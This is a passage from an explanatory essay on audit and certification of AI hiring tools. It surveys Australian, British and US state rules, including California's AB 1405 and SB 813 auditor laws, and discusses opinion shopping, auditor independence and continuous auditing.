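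An applicant could then learn that software helps choose whom the employer interviews, but the employer need not test the software or say in the policy how often it is wrong. Disclosure would not have corrected Robodebt either, because the fault was in the rule itself.

Australia's federal, state and territory ministers agreed a national framework for AI assurance in government in 2024. Its five "cornerstones" are governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Agencies use it to assess their own systems against Australia's AI ethics principles. The framework gives them good questions to ask but sets no numerical limit on how far a decision may depart from what an expert would decide.

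The British government wants a market in third-party assurance but has not made audits of AI systems a general legal duty. In its September 2025 roadmap, it favours starting with the people who do assurance work. A group of professional and other bodies would develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to a register of qualified practitioners. The government considered accrediting assurance firms too, but judged that the standards were not mature enough. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

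### US states

American employers can be liable for using a discriminatory program even where no law specifically covers AI. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that the main federal discrimination laws apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and protect applicants whom software rejects before anyone reads their files. The federal agency responsible for these laws withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2025, but the laws did not change.

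Several states have added their own duties. In Illinois, since January 2026, an employer violates civil-rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Illinois also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires notice to employees (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). A tester can easily check the zip code ban by changing the zip code and seeing whether the score changes. A discriminatory effect is harder to establish because the tester needs to know each applicant's group.

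In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes in detail. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of organisations that the state recognises as independent verifiers. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

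AB 1405 sets fairly strict independence rules for auditors. They may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

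However, neither law requires a company to have an audit. SB 813 does encourage audits, since one can help reduce a company's liability for harm. The definition of a covered audit is also narrow. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor could therefore approve a screener's documentation and controls without comparing any of its scores with a recruiter's. It's also possible that a tester who searched for the largest disagreement only to help the recruiter would not be conducting a covered audit.

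Another Californian law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state's chamber of commerce objected that the law's definitions were too broad or missing. The word "solely" is likely to cause the most argument. If software recommends 200 dismissals and a manager approves them all in ten minutes, or three seconds each, it is hard to say that a person decided. The benefit to workers will depend on how much independent review the courts expect.

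### Is certification ready?

People have hoped for some time that research would make it possible to certify algorithms, and the Deakin group's Research Council project was meant to provide a platform for doing so. In *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, Akula and Garibay (2021) imagined audits as a formal guarantee that algorithms are "legal, ethical, and safe", with certification as the final confirmation. They proposed giving auditors more access as the risk increases, from a checklist for the least risky systems to every detail of the model for the most risky.

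The practical case for certification is that a small employer cannot run a search with hundreds of expert readings for each product it considers, but a supplier could pay for one and share the result with all its customers. Without a certificate, the employer has to rely on the supplier's advertising. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

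Sceptics reply that there are not yet agreed criteria for an audit. Experts disagree about how to measure fairness, as they did over COMPAS. Lam and colleagues found that no set of audit criteria had been widely adopted, and that auditors had no shared terms for their results comparable to the four standard opinions in financial auditing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members would rather avoid the audits, agrees with the auditors on this point. It opposed the Californian laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing.

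A certificate can avoid much of this disagreement by making a narrower claim. For example, an auditor can already check the claim "This version gives the same score when only the applicant's name changes, in all but 1 in 1,000 tested pairs" without first agreeing on a definition of fairness. A certificate that a system is "assured" in the Deakin sense would need to state the gold standard, the tolerance, the set of scenarios and the assumptions behind the limits. Some buyers would ignore these details and remember only that the product had a certificate, but careful buyers could check them.

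Payment is a harder problem because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. A supplier that can keep failed audits secret needs only one pass. If five auditors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of failing a doubtful screener, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Lam and colleagues say that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win business. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor in New York that awarded passes even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

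Defenders of certification reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the accounts useful. But financial auditing has much older rules on independence and stronger sanctions. Lam and colleagues list measures that could help, such as making auditors legally liable for false assurance, barring them from selling other services to the same client and having the government select them. A regulator could also require companies to register each audit before it begins, so that abandoned audits would be visible. This would make opinion shopping harder and add little burden. Lam and colleagues disclose an interest in the subject, since all six work for BABL AI, which sells these audits and produced 16 per cent of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. That makes their criticism of the industry more credible and their case for more auditing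 slightly less so.

Certificates also go out of date. Local Law 144 lets an employer use a tool for a year after its audit. If the supplier updates the tool every month, the employer could use eleven later versions before the next audit is due. Some of the 2024 audits in New York appeared to use data from the same period as those from 2023, so a newer audit may not contain newer evidence. The EU AI Act is stricter about updates because it requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, although it exempts changes in a learning system that the provider planned and assessed at the start.

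Akula and Garibay propose continuous auditing. For a screener, this could mean tying the certificate to a hash of the program and testing each new version on reserved applications that recruiters have already scored. The certificate would lapse automatically if the hash changed before the new version passed. This would catch many updates that made the screener worse, though it would have the same limits as any retest against old scores.

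Today, organisations can most readily certify the people and procedures around an algorithm. The British roadmap and the Californian registry both begin with auditors. A company can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, without anyone examining a particular program's decisions. These schemes help because competent auditors and orderly records make good testing more likely, but a recruiter who wants to know where the screener disagrees with her would still have to ask for the test results.
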